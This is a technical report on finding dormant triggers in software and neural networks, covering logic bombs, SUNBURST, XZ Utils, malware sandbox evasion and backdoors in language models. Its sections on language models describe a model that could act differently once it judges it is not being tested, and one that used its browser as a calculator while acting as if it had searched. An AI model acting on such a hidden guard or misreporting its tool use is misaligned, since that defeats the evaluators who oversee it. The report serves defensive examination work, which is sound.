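# Finding dormant and narrowly targeted triggers in software and neural networks

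## What a dormant trigger is and what an examiner must decide

Some software contains code that does nothing unusual until a particular event or condition, called the trigger, occurs. The trigger might be a date, the disappearance of an employee's account, the program running on one particular machine, or someone typing a secret phrase. The best-known example of such code is the logic bomb, which the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines in its glossary entry *logic bomb* as code that someone intentionally inserts to "set off a malicious function when specified conditions are met". Researchers have also trained neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI systems, to behave in the same way.

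The examiner is usually someone who must sign off on a working system, such as an auditor, a buyer of industrial controllers, or a company about to release a model. They must say whether it contains a hidden behaviour before that behaviour runs. This is awkward because, if the designer was competent, nothing has gone wrong yet.

### Guard, payload and carrier

Stripped down, a program with a dormant trigger has this form:

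`if g(x) then payload, else normal`

Here `g` is the guard, the part that checks whether the trigger is present. The payload is the hidden behaviour, and "normal" is everything the program is supposed to do. The input `x` is everything the program can read when it runs, including what a user types, the clock, the files on the disk, the list of user accounts, the attached hardware and anything the program remembers from earlier. Most of the cases below depend on parts of `x` other than what the user types.

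The formula makes precise the often vague claim that such code shows "no runtime anomaly" before it fires. If N is a clean version of the program and P is the suspect one, the claim is that P(x) = N(x) for every `x` where `g(x)` is false. Comparing outputs on those inputs therefore can't reveal the trigger. The only remaining difference is the work of checking `g`, such as a few extra instructions, one more read of the clock, or perhaps one more query in a server's log.

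An examiner can sometimes catch a trigger reading the clock, but ordinary programs do this all the time, so a clock reading alone is weak evidence. MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of attack techniques, concedes in *System Time Discovery* (2017) that preventive controls do little here because the technique abuses normal system features. For detection, it recommends looking for an unusual process that reads the time and soon afterwards schedules a task or sleeps for a long while.

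The carrier is everything that brings the guard and payload onto a system and keeps them there, such as an infected installer, a stolen password or an entry that restarts the code after a reboot. The formula does not include the carrier, which is usually not dormant. So a guard and payload can be undetectable until they fire, even if their carrier leaves many traces on the machine.

*Backdoors* (Thomas and Francillon, 2018) divides the subject differently, describing a software backdoor through four components: an input source, a trigger mechanism, a payload and the privileged state that the attacker reaches. The trigger mechanism is what this report calls the guard. The privileged state suits a backdoor in the everyday sense of a hidden way in, but it suits a logic bomb that only wipes disks less well.

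Harmless software can also have this structure. For example, trial software that stops working after thirty days has a date guard. To report a finding, an examiner must also identify the payload, or at least have a good reason to think there is one.

### Four kinds of guard

Guards differ in what they read, and this decides what an examiner would have to do to set them off.

- A date or delay: Shamoon, a piece of disk-wiping malware, runs its payload only if the system clock is past a preset date.
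- A change of state: a developer's code locks everyone out once the developer's own account stops working.
- A target fingerprint: CanisterWorm, a worm that security companies described in March 2026, checks whether the machine's time zone is Iran's.
- A secret input: the 1998 server software for the game Quake accepted administrator commands from anyone who sent a password built into the code, from the right range of network addresses.

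Date guards take several forms. In MITRE's catalogue, the malware GoldMax compares the current time with a value written into the program, so someone reading the program can find the date. DCSrv, which encrypts its victims' files, takes the date from a configuration value, so an examiner needs the configuration too. The wiper DEADWOOD starts at a set time, or immediately if that time has passed, so it would start immediately on a test machine with its clock set far ahead.

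Fingerprints can be much more specific than a time zone. MITRE's *Execution Guardrails* lists network share names, attached physical devices, particular files, the company domain that a computer has joined and its network addresses. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, is the famous example. Fingerprints are easy to confuse with a more common trick, in which malware checks for signs that it is on an analyst's test machine. MITRE distinguishes the two: malware that evades analysts runs unless it finds those signs, while code with a target fingerprint runs only if it finds a match. An examiner can defeat the evasion check by making the test machine look like an ordinary office computer, but this won't activate code with a target fingerprint, because an ordinary office computer doesn't match the target.

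A secret input, unlike a date, works only if somebody sends it. Infosec Institute's *Hardware attacks, backdoors and electronic component qualification* makes this distinction for hidden logic in chips, between "time bombs", which need nothing further from the attacker, and "cheat codes", which need a second route into the device. That extra step lets the attacker choose when the logic activates. The code must also be unusual enough that validation tests never supply it by accident. It can arrive in one piece or as a sequence of pieces, and in the second case no single input will activate the hidden logic.

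A trigger can also combine these kinds. Veracode's *Detecting Certified Pre owned Software and Devices* (2009) describes the Quake guard as involving both a secret (the password) and a check on where the message came from. Someone who guessed the password but tried it from the wrong network would have learned nothing.

### Davis Lu's kill switch

Davis Lu worked as a software developer from November 2007 to October 2019 for a company based in Beachwood, Ohio. ITPro's *'Insiders don't need to break in'* identifies the company as Eaton, a power management firm. In 2018 a reorganisation reduced Lu's responsibilities and system access. Lu then began to sabotage the company's systems, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network* (2025).

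The sabotage had several parts, and only one of them was dormant. Lu wrote "infinite loops", code that kept starting new Java threads (parallel strands of work inside a program) without ending the old ones, until the server hung or crashed. Lu also deleted colleagues' profile files. And Lu planted a kill switch under the name "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". Active Directory is Microsoft's system for keeping a company's list of accounts and permissions. In the notation above:

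`g(x)`: Lu's account in the directory is no longer enabled

`payload`: lock out all users

`normal`: let users in as usual

There was hardly a carrier to speak of. Lu had legitimate access as a developer and did not need to break in.

On August 4, 2019, the company's production servers crashed. The 2021 indictment, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Software developer charged with damaging the computer system of a Cleveland company*, alleged that staff found unauthorised code causing the loop on a server, along with the code that deleted profiles. During this time Lu's account was enabled, so `g` was false and the kill switch did not affect anyone's login. On September 9 the company put Lu on leave, asked for the laptop back and disabled Lu's credentials. This made `g` true and locked out thousands of users around the world. In total, Lu's sabotage cost the company hundreds of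 thousands of dollars.

The Justice Department's accounts differ slightly. Two of them give September 9 as the date the company terminated Lu, but they also describe the employment as continuing into October, so it seems more likely that Lu was placed on leave. The accounts also differ on the trigger condition. Two give it as the disabling of Lu's credentials, while *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code* (2025) gives it as the removal of Lu's name from the directory. The code's name fits the first version. The difference would not matter to a jury, but it would matter to an examiner because a disabled account can still be in the directory, so a test that meets one condition may not meet the other.

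ITPro reported, based on court filings, that security staff discovered Lu's activities while trying to fix the crashes, and that they linked the loop code to a device using Lu's user ID and to a server that only Lu and other developers could reach. The announcement of the indictment does not mention the kill switch. If Lu had planted only the kill switch, there would have been no crash in August and probably no investigation before September 9.

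On March 7, 2025, a federal jury in Cleveland convicted Lu of intentionally damaging protected computers, which carries a maximum sentence of ten years in prison (U.S. Department of Justice, *Texas Man Convicted of Sabotaging his Employer's Computer Systems and Deleting Data*, 2025). Lu sought a new trial without success (Varona, *Coder Gets 4 Years For 'Kill Switch' On Ex-Employer's System*, 2025). On August 21, 2025, Judge Pamela A. Barker sentenced Lu to four years in prison and three years of supervised release, with the amount of restitution to be set later.

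### Testing and inspection

An examiner can study a system like this from outside or from inside. In black-box testing, the outside approach, the examiner judges the system only by its outputs for chosen inputs. To find the kill switch this way, a tester would have needed copies of the software and the directory, and would have had to disable Lu's account in the copied directory and then try to log in as someone else. A tester who already suspected Lu could have done this in an afternoon, but one who didn't would have had no particular reason to try it.

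Inspection means examining a program's code or a neural network's internal numbers. Someone who read as far as "IsDLEnabledinAD" would have found a check on one named employee's account placed before everyone's login, and it is hard to think of an honest reason for that. Inspection is attractive because the examiner doesn't have to guess the trigger in advance, but the examiner needs access to the code and has to reach the right line.

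Thomas and Francillon observed in 2018 that automated tools were scarce and that laborious manual analysis still accounted for the vast majority of backdoor discoveries in real products. This is decent evidence that reading code worked better than the alternatives available then, but weaker evidence that it is reliable, because the count excludes backdoors that nobody found.

A neural network is harder to read than ordinary software because its behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, not from instructions that a person or a tool wrote. The network turns its input, such as a picture or a passage of text, into numbers. It multiplies and adds these in layer after layer, with a simple non-linear step in between, and converts the last layer's numbers into an output. The multipliers are called weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights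 so that the outputs on example data move closer to the wanted ones. The intermediate values are called activations, and they change with every input, whereas the weights normally stay fixed after training.

A backdoor in a neural network is a behaviour that someone has trained into the weights and that appears only when a trigger is in the input. (In ordinary software the word has an overlapping but different meaning, usually a hidden way in, as with the Quake server.) The formula with `g` still describes what such a network does, but nobody wrote the guard or the payload as code, so there is no "if" statement to find. Both are patterns in the same weights that produce the network's normal behaviour.

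The network also has a narrower `x`. Without tools or surrounding software, it has access only to its input, so it cannot check a clock or a list of accounts. A backdoor that depends on the date works only if the input contains the date or something that reveals it.

### The verdicts

At the end of an examination, an examiner can honestly report one of four things about a given suspicion. "Clean" is not one of them, because it would mean that no `x` leads to a hidden behaviour, and almost nobody can establish that for a system of significant size.

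The first verdict is "found", which means the examiner can point to the guard and describe what the payload does, and ideally has made it fire in a safe copy. A neural network may have no guard to point to, so an input that reliably brings out the behaviour may have to be enough. The verdict does not depend on anyone's intentions, because the code often looks the same whether a built-in password was put there as a deliberate way in or left behind by a programmer after debugging.

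The second is "excluded for a stated class of triggers", and its value depends on how precisely the class is described. If an examiner had run Eaton's software with the clock set ten years ahead and seen nothing odd, they could fairly have excluded a simple guard that becomes true after some date within those ten years and stays true. The test would not have ruled out a guard that is true on one day only, or one that depends on Lu's account.

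Third, the examiner may find an encrypted payload and be unable to read it. Some attackers store no key. Their code computes the key from values it collects on the machine, and only the intended target has the right ones. MITRE lists this as environmental keying. The examiner can see the encrypted block and the routine that tries to decrypt it, and may be able to tell which values go into the key, but can't say what the block would do. This result is very different from finding nothing, and for most buyers it ought to be reason enough to refuse the software.

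The remaining verdict is "not decided". The examiner may have run out of time, the supplier may have withheld the source code, or the class of possible triggers may have been too wide for the method. This verdict is acceptable, but people rarely state it explicitly. "We tested extensively and found nothing" also means "not decided", unless the examiner goes on to name the triggers that the tests covered.

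## How much testing can rule out

If an examiner runs a program a million times and nothing unusual happens, a short calculation shows how much this rules out.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the payload fires in any one test. If the tests are independent, the chance that all N of them come out clean is (1 − p)^N. The examiner wants the largest p that would still leave a clean record reasonably likely, and by convention that means a chance of at least 5%. So the limit is where

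`(1 − p)^N = 0.05`

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/N. This result is called the rule of three. After N clean tests, the upper 95% confidence limit on the firing rate is roughly 3/N.

Doctors have the same problem with rare complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who have more than 30 patients and have not yet seen a particular complication. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, point out that the exact limit is also easy to compute, but the approximation is very accurate for large N. Even at N = 30, it gives 10%, while the exact limit is 9.5%.

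A million clean tests therefore put the upper limit on the firing rate at 3 in a million. If people use the program a billion times a day, the trigger could still fire up to 3,000 times a day. The true rate may well be zero, but the tests can't distinguish zero from 3,000 a day. Lowering the limit to one firing a day would take three billion clean tests, as many runs as all the users together make in three days.

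### What the limit covers

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, an extract from a statistics textbook, states that the rule requires independent trials with a constant probability. Dormant triggers tend to violate both conditions.

Davis Lu's kill switch at Eaton locked everyone out once Lu's account stopped working. If Eaton had tested a million logins in August 2019, none would have triggered a lockout, because the account was still enabled. The rule of three would have given an upper bound of 3 lockouts per million logins. The following month, the company disabled the account and the kill switch fired. The calculation would have been correct, but the kill switch depended on the state of Lu's account, and all million logins would have tested the same state.

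p is the probability that `g(x)` is true when the tester chooses `x` in a particular way. For a date guard, p is zero until the date, however large N is. For a guard that checks for a target machine's fingerprint, p is zero on every other machine. An accurate report would therefore give the limit as 3 in a million only for inputs like these, on this machine, at this date and with these accounts.

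Researchers have found some date guards whose trigger dates have not yet passed. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) describes nine packages on NuGet, a public library of ready-made code for Microsoft's .NET platform. Developers had downloaded them 9,488 times. The packages work as advertised, and the malicious part is about 20 lines among thousands. One package starts crashing the application after August 8, 2027, and several others after November 29, 2028. Even then, each database query has only a 20% chance of causing the crash.

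The hard part is thinking to move the clock. A tester who set it to 2029 and ran a single query would still have an 80% chance of seeing nothing. But once the date has passed, the probability is constant from query to query, so the rule of three works again, and 15 clean queries would be enough to put the rate below 20%. Pandya estimates that at 100 queries a minute, the application would crash in about three seconds.

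### Guessing a secret input

A tester could in principle guess a secret input by luck, and the chance depends on the number of possible values. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so a five-token phrase from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 100,000^5 = 10^25 possible values. The table assumes that the attacker picked the secret at random.

| Secret | Possible values | Chance that a million random guesses include it | Time to try them all at a million a second |
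|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit value | 4.3 × 10^9 | 1 in 4,300 | 72 minutes |
| Five-token phrase | 10^25 | 1 in 10^19 | 320 billion years |
| 256-bit value | 1.2 × 10^77 | 1 in 10^71 | 4 × 10^63 years |

A tester can find a 32-bit secret by trying all 4.3 billion values, if they know where to enter it and the program answers quickly. At a thousand tests a second, this takes about 50 days. Trying every value in order settles whether a trigger of this class exists, while random guessing takes about 13 billion tests to reach 95% confidence.

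Brute force is hopeless for the other two. Real phrases are somewhat easier to find than the table suggests, because people choose words that go together. If the trigger works anywhere in the prompt, a 1,000-token prompt also tests 996 five-token sequences at once, which cuts the time for the five-token phrase to roughly 320 million years.

A more basic problem with random testing is that the attacker already knows the trigger and will fire the payload on the first attempt. A million clean random inputs correctly show that random inputs rarely fire the payload, but that limit has almost no bearing on the risk from an attacker.

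### Moving the clock

More tests of the same kind don't help much, so testers try to make the trigger more likely to fire. If it depends on the date, they can change the date the program sees. The security company FireEye's patent *Detecting delayed activation malware* describes a system that intercepts a program's requests for the time and returns a time much later than the real one.

Speeding up a machine's clock to look for date triggers is easy and worth doing, but it can fail in surprising ways. *Temporal Search* (Crandall, Wassermann and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of the Kama Sutra worm, which deletes files on the third day of every month. The worm checks the date only once, 30 minutes after it infects the machine or the machine restarts. If a tester infects a machine on January 1 and then runs the clock through a year in an hour, the worm checks the date on January 1 and never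 again. To catch it, the tester has to set a date, restart the machine, wait half an hour, and repeat with the next date. Covering every day of one year this way takes nearly eight days on one machine, and would still miss a worm that waits 40 minutes before checking.

Crandall and colleagues also warn that malware can detect a very fast clock, and that some behaviour may not occur on a busy machine because the program doesn't get to run during the right stretch of simulated time. Another worm they discuss, Sober.X, got the time from a server on the network, so a tester would have had to fake the server's responses as well.

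The order of the test steps also matters. According to MITRE's *Delay Execution* (2025), the malware used to attack users of the 3CX phone software picked a random date one to four weeks ahead and slept until then. Setting the clock five weeks ahead after installation should wake the malware, but doing so before installation probably wouldn't, because the malware would count its delay from the false date.

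Moving the clock forward can even hide a payload. Sharp7Extend, one of the packages in Pandya's report, is for software that communicates with programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that control machinery such as motors and valves. It crashes the program at random from installation until June 6, 2028. A tester who set the clock to 2029 would see fewer problems than one who left it alone, so a sensible test plan includes a run at today's date.

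### Skipping the wait

Sharp7Extend has a second payload with a much shorter delay. Between 30 and 90 minutes after the program starts, 80% of its commands to the PLC begin to fail while the program still reports success, so a half-hour acceptance test would miss the failures.

Analysts with many suspicious programs to check can't spend close to half an hour on each. They use sandboxes, isolated machines that run a program for a fixed time and record what it does. In *Does every second count?*, Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues (2021) measured how much more longer runs reveal. Most samples ran for either less than two minutes or more than ten, and 98% of the code blocks that ran at all did so within the first two minutes.

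This is a good reason to use short runs for sorting malware from harmless files, but not for ruling out a dormant trigger. The 98% is a share of the code that ran, so it leaves out any payload that never fired.

Sandboxes can see more of a program's behavior in a short run by skipping its requests to sleep, which is called sleep patching. *Malware Dynamic Analysis Evasion Techniques* (2018) reports that this worked in some cases but kept some malware inactive. That malware waits a set time for a person to do something, such as click, and the shortened wait ended before anyone did. Malware authors responded by replacing sleep with long stretches of pointless work, which is harder for a sandbox to skip because it looks like ordinary computation.

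Each countermeasure takes time to develop and slows the analysis, which limits how many programs an analyst can process (*Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, 2021). When an examiner has one important system to judge, the simplest countermeasure is often to let it run for longer. This doesn't help much against malware like BRICKSTORM. MITRE records a version that waited for a fixed date months ahead before it contacted its operators.

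### Imitating the target

If a trigger checks for a fingerprint of its target, a tester can try to build a machine that passes the check. This is easier for a tester who works for the likely target. For example, a water company worried about its pumps can copy its own setup, with the same controllers, network names and company domain, and a fingerprint aimed at the company should match the copy. The copy may need expensive duplicate hardware, and it will still differ from the original in details such as serial numbers.

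An antivirus company has to guess who the target is. Suppose the fingerprint consists of ten yes-or-no properties. If the testers know which ten, they can try all 1,024 combinations in about a week at ten minutes each. Usually they don't know which ten, and they can't learn from near misses, because a machine with nine properties right produces the same output as a machine with none.

The copy also has to look like a real machine, because code can combine a fingerprint with a check for analysts' equipment. *Detecting Hardware-Assisted Virtualization* describes detection methods that recognised all 31 public sandboxes on which they were tested.

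For a language model, imitation means making the input look like real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They kept the start of each conversation and had a new model write the next reply. They also asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to judge whether a conversation was a test. It classed 98.9% to 100% of ordinary evaluations as tests, but only 5.12% of the simulated conversations and 5.38% of real traffic.

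So if a model had a guard that amounted to "this isn't a test", and could tell tests from real use about as well as GPT-5.2, ordinary evaluations would almost never satisfy it and the simulation usually would. Simulation is less convincing where the model uses outside tools. The largest error was for cases where the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2. The gap arose mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one.

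The rule of three also applies to simulation. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of one million. Because the conversations all come from the past, they would also rarely contain a trigger such as a future date.

### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

The tests described so far give a yes or no result. A language model's output is partly random, so a tester can also measure how often the same question leads to a bad answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. The paper's method can estimate such probabilities with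 10 to 20 times fewer samples by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference. But the method starts from a known input, so it can't search for an unknown trigger.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these small probabilities to predict failures that their tests had not yet produced. Their method works as follows:

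1. For each test query, measure the probability p that the model produces the bad output.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Let S(ψ) be the fraction of queries that score above ψ. Among the highest scores, ln S(ψ) is often close to a straight line, aψ + b.
4. Fit the line to the ten highest scores, then extend it to the point where S = 1/n. This gives a forecast of the highest score among n queries.

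In the main experiment, the queries tried to get instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

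The rule of three gives only an upper limit on the failure rate, while this method predicts how bad the worst query will be. But the prediction depends on the tail being smooth, so that queries that nearly cause a failure provide information about those that do. It also assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution.

When a guard is either satisfied or not, near misses can't be used to predict failures. Suppose one query in a billion contains the trigger, and the model then produces the payload almost every time. A test set of 1,000 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of including the trigger. If it doesn't, every score is the same as for a clean model, because the two models behave identically whenever `g(x)` is false. The ten highest scores, the line drawn through them and the forecast are therefore also the same, and no other way of drawing the line would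 separate the models. Yet over ten billion queries, the clean model might do nothing worse than the line predicts, while the other would produce the payload about ten times.

A milder version of this happens with ordinary prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the forecast tends to be too low when later use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. In one experiment, they told a model to keep a password secret and made 0.32% of the prompts especially effective attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, but a later set of 891 usually contained at least one. They also measured how likely each model was to begin its reply with an offensive word when given real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

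Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. In the password experiment, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But the retraining requires examples of the rare inputs, which someone looking for an unknown trigger doesn't have.

Another approach is to reach the rare behaviour in steps. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, look for prompts that make a model write far too much or repeat itself. They keep the prompts with the worst results, generate variations on them and repeat, so that a very small probability becomes a product of larger ones. Six steps, each with a probability of one in ten, give a probability of one in a million. They could estimate the probability of severe cases from as few as 200 tests, though the result holds only for the artificial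 distribution of prompts they chose. The method doesn't work on an all-or-nothing guard, because every prompt without the trigger gets the same score for the payload, so there are no better prompts to keep. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), poses the problem of estimating the probability of outputs too rare to sample, and some methods for it use the network's internals.

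A neural network's check for its trigger may be less exact than a password check in code, because it is learned in training. If the first token of a five-token trigger made the payload slightly more likely, and each further token added to the effect, a tester could find the trigger one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that would take at most 5 × 100,000 = 500,000 guesses, compared with 100,000^5 = 10^25 for the whole phrase at once.

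## Traces left by the parts that are not dormant

An examiner who can't guess the trigger can still look for the parts of the program that run before it arrives. The carrier has to get onto the machine and stay there, and the guard has to keep checking for the trigger, so either can leave traces. Traces other than the payload led to the discovery of both Stuxnet and the malicious code in event-stream, a JavaScript package. Stuxnet came to light because a customer's computer in Iran kept restarting, and the event-stream code was found because a developer asked about an odd warning message.

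### What may show before the payload fires

Every trace in this table also has innocent causes, which is the main difficulty in using them.

| Trace | What the examiner would see | Tool | Common innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | A new or changed program file | File-integrity checker, which compares files with a stored record | A software update |
| Persistence | A new service, scheduled task or start-up entry | List of start-up entries, compared with an older list | Newly installed software |
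| Unexpected library or driver | An unsigned file, or a system file's name in the wrong folder | Signature checker; endpoint monitoring | A program that ships its own copy |
| Polling the clock or machine | Repeated reads of the time, running programs or attached drives | Debugger; system-call tracer | Schedulers and licence checks |
| Polling the network | Regular lookups or connections | DNS log; packet capture | Update checks |
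| Listening to the network | A network interface that accepts traffic meant for other machines | List of interface settings; endpoint monitoring | Network diagnostics |
| Added delay | Slower responses or more processor use | Timing against an older version; profiler | A bug or a new feature |

Endpoint monitoring software records which programs start on a computer, which files they load and where they connect. A system-call tracer records a program's requests to the operating system, and a profiler measures where a program spends its processor time. DNS translates domain names into addresses, and a DNS log lists the names each machine looked up.

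Polling the clock is probably the hardest of these to see. On Linux, programs usually read the time from memory that the operating system shares with them, without making a system call, so a system-call tracer doesn't record these reads.

Malware can be easier to detect while it waits than while it checks for its trigger. A program that simply sleeps uses almost no processor time, but some malware fills the wait with activity. MITRE records that Mustang Panda, an espionage group, used 70 pings (short test messages) to a public internet address as a timer, and a packet capture would show all of them. Other malware makes huge numbers of pointless system requests, which can fill an analyst's log with junk but are also conspicuous.

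MITRE suggests detecting delays by looking for sleep requests in short-lived programs that a script started with little user activity. This should catch crude installers, but it would tend to miss a delay inside a service meant to run for months, where more careful attackers have put theirs.

### SUNBURST: found after its operators acted

In 2020, attackers hid a backdoor called SUNBURST in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network-management product. The U.S. government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers had broken into the system that builds Orion, so the updates carried SolarWinds' valid signature, and customers installed them as usual, starting that March. A signature check would have passed, and a file-integrity checker would have reported a change, as it does after every update.

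FireEye described SUNBURST's guard in December 2020. The malware stayed dormant for up to two weeks after installation, then checked that it was running inside the expected Orion process and that the machine had joined a company domain. It stopped if the domain's name suggested one of SolarWinds' own machines or a test network, and it also looked for analysts' tools.

If its initial checks passed, SUNBURST looked up a name under the domain avsvmcloud.com. The name encoded information about the victim, and the operators used the DNS reply to tell the backdoor whether to continue. About 18,000 customers installed an affected update. In February 2021, the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies where the operators had gone beyond this initial infection.

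SUNBURST had two triggers. The first was the passage of time on a suitable machine, which led only to the DNS lookup. A patient tester with a realistic copy of a company network could have triggered that lookup. The second was the operators' decision to attack a particular victim, which a tester could not have caused by changing the clock.

FireEye was one of the victims. Its staff noticed that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account, then discovered that intruders had stolen the company's hacking tools. They traced the intrusion to an Orion server, took the Orion software apart and found SUNBURST, more than eight months after the first bad updates. The investigation started from the phone registration, which the operators made after the payload had activated.

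The lookups had been visible much earlier. Kim Zetter reported in Wired in 2023 that the U.S. Department of Justice noticed a trial Orion server contacting an unfamiliar system in late May 2020. The department called in Mandiant, then part of FireEye, and SolarWinds' engineers looked for a flaw in their code, but neither company found the backdoor. An odd connection from a network-management server has many possible explanations, and nobody identified the right one until December.

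### Longer waits: 3CX and BRICKSTORM

A delay hides a network trace only from people who stop watching before the delay ends. The malware in the 2023 attack on 3CX users waited a random one to four weeks before making network contact, so an examiner who watches more machines is likely to see a trace sooner.

Suppose each machine's date is equally likely to fall anywhere between day 7 and day 28. A two-week test on one machine then has a one-in-three chance of seeing the malware wake. With ten machines that choose their dates independently, the chance that at least one wakes in two weeks is

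`1 − (2/3)^10 = 98%`

If a company updates 1,000 computers at the same moment, the first should become active about half an hour after the seven-day mark. Randomising the wait stops all the machines from making contact at once, which would be conspicuous, but it also gives a large company an early warning if someone is watching its whole network.

Extra machines don't help when the trigger is a fixed date. One copy of BRICKSTORM, a backdoor for long-term espionage, was set to stay silent until a date months away. Google's Mandiant reported in September 2025 that the intruders had installed this copy after the victim began investigating them. Investigators who cleaned up the rest of the intrusion and then watched the network for a month would have seen no activity from it.

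BRICKSTORM also tends to be installed on specialised servers, such as those that manage virtual machines, where companies usually can't install endpoint monitoring. The remaining traces are the file on the disk and whatever restarts it after a reboot. Someone who found the file could read the date in it, whereas the 3CX malware's code contains only the range.

### XZ Utils: half a second per login

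The XZ Utils backdoor is the best example of a trace that led to a discovery before any known attack. XZ Utils is a free set of data-compression tools that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for more than two years, became a maintainer and put a backdoor into the versions released in February and March 2024.

The attacker targeted sshd, the program that lets administrators log in to a Linux machine remotely. On some Linux systems, sshd indirectly loads the XZ compression library, so the attacker could reach sshd through that library.

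Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who also works on the PostgreSQL database, was measuring small changes in database speed and wanted little else running on the machine. Failed logins were using a surprising amount of processor time. A profiler traced the time to the compression library but not to a specific function. Freund then remembered strange memory errors from a few weeks earlier, in automated database tests that ran after a software update.

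On March 29, 2024, Freund posted the findings to a public security mailing list. A failed login that used to take 0.299 seconds now took 0.807 seconds. The slow step was a search through sshd's memory for the functions that the backdoor needed to modify. The search was part of the carrier and ran at the start of every connection, whoever was logging in. The check for the attacker's secret input took hardly any time by comparison, so the attacker could have removed the trace by making the search faster, without changing the check.

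The delay appeared only under some conditions. When Freund first started sshd by hand, it ran at normal speed, because the backdoor checked how the program had been started. Some debugging tools also kept the backdoor from activating. An examiner who timed a copy of the program on a test bench might well have measured nothing unusual.

The backdoor left another trace, which nobody had followed up. The build instructions that installed it were in the release archives but not in the project's public code repository. Comparing the two would have shown an extra file, but also many harmless differences, because release archives for this kind of project normally contain generated files that the repository lacks.

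When Freund published his post, he had not yet worked out what the backdoor checked for, but he inferred from its position in the login process that it probably gave someone access. Over the next few days, other researchers established that it took commands from a key sent during a login attempt and ran them only if they were signed with the attacker's private key. The code contained only the matching public key, from which nobody can feasibly compute the private key. Researchers could still trigger a copy of the backdoor by replacing the attacker's public key with their own.

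The affected versions had been out for about five weeks and had mainly reached test editions of Linux. Freund said the discovery had taken many coincidences. That seems right, so the case is weak evidence that timing will expose the next backdoor of this kind.

### SLEEPWALKER: found as a file

The SUNBURST and XZ Utils backdoors both did extra work that somebody could notice. SLEEPWALKER, a Windows backdoor that the malware researcher Dominik Reichel described on August 24, 2026, does much less. According to The Hacker News' *New SLEEPWALKER Backdoor Waits for One Crafted Packet* (2026), it contains no internet addresses and makes no outbound connections of its own, but waits for one packet (a small unit of network data).

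The carrier is a file called dpapi.dll, named after a genuine Windows library. It is meant to sit in the same folder as ERAAgent.exe, a management program from the security company ESET, which then loads it each time the ESET service starts. Writing a file there requires administrator rights, so an attacker must already control the machine.

Once loaded, SLEEPWALKER decrypts a five-byte instruction to watch every network interface indefinitely. According to PolySwarm's *SLEEPWALKER* (2026), it accepts a packet only if the packet has the right structure, passes a checksum, and then decrypts correctly, which also proves that the sender knew the key. Cyber Security News' *New Windows Backdoor Hides Inside ESET Agent and Wakes Up* adds that it does not reply to packets that fail. A tester who sent millions of random packets would therefore get the same silence from an infected machine as from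 a clean one.

Port scans don't detect SLEEPWALKER either. A program that expects network messages normally opens a port, a numbered entry point that a scanner can find. SLEEPWALKER doesn't need one because it reads copies of all traffic passing the interface. The genuine ESET program also continues to use the network, so connections from the process don't look suspicious.

The visible traces of listening are on the machine itself. SLEEPWALKER switches the network interfaces into promiscuous mode, in which they pass on everything they receive, so that it can see packets meant for other machines. Network diagnostic tools do this too. Suppose a company has 10,000 computers, of which 50 run such tools and one has SLEEPWALKER. Listing the computers with interfaces in promiscuous mode would leave 51 to check. Searching those for an unsigned dpapi.dll in the same folder as ERAAgent.exe would reduce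 the list to one.

Some of the published warning signs probably appear too late to help. SLEEPWALKER can change two Windows security settings so that other machines can reach it without a password, and Cyber Security News lists both changes as signs of infection. But the stored instruction only makes the malware listen. The changes are for a communication channel that an operator would have to request in a later command, so a copy that is still waiting has most likely not changed either setting.

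As far as anyone has reported, none of these traces led to the discovery. TechRadar's *New Windows malware lays dormant until a custom command activates it* reports that in 2025 someone submitted the file to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. Reichel then found it while examining what Cyber Security News calls an unremarkable sample. Reichel had only that file, did not know where it came from, and could not establish whether anyone had ever used it. Fast16, an older piece of sabotage software, also spent years in a public malware collection before anyone understood it.

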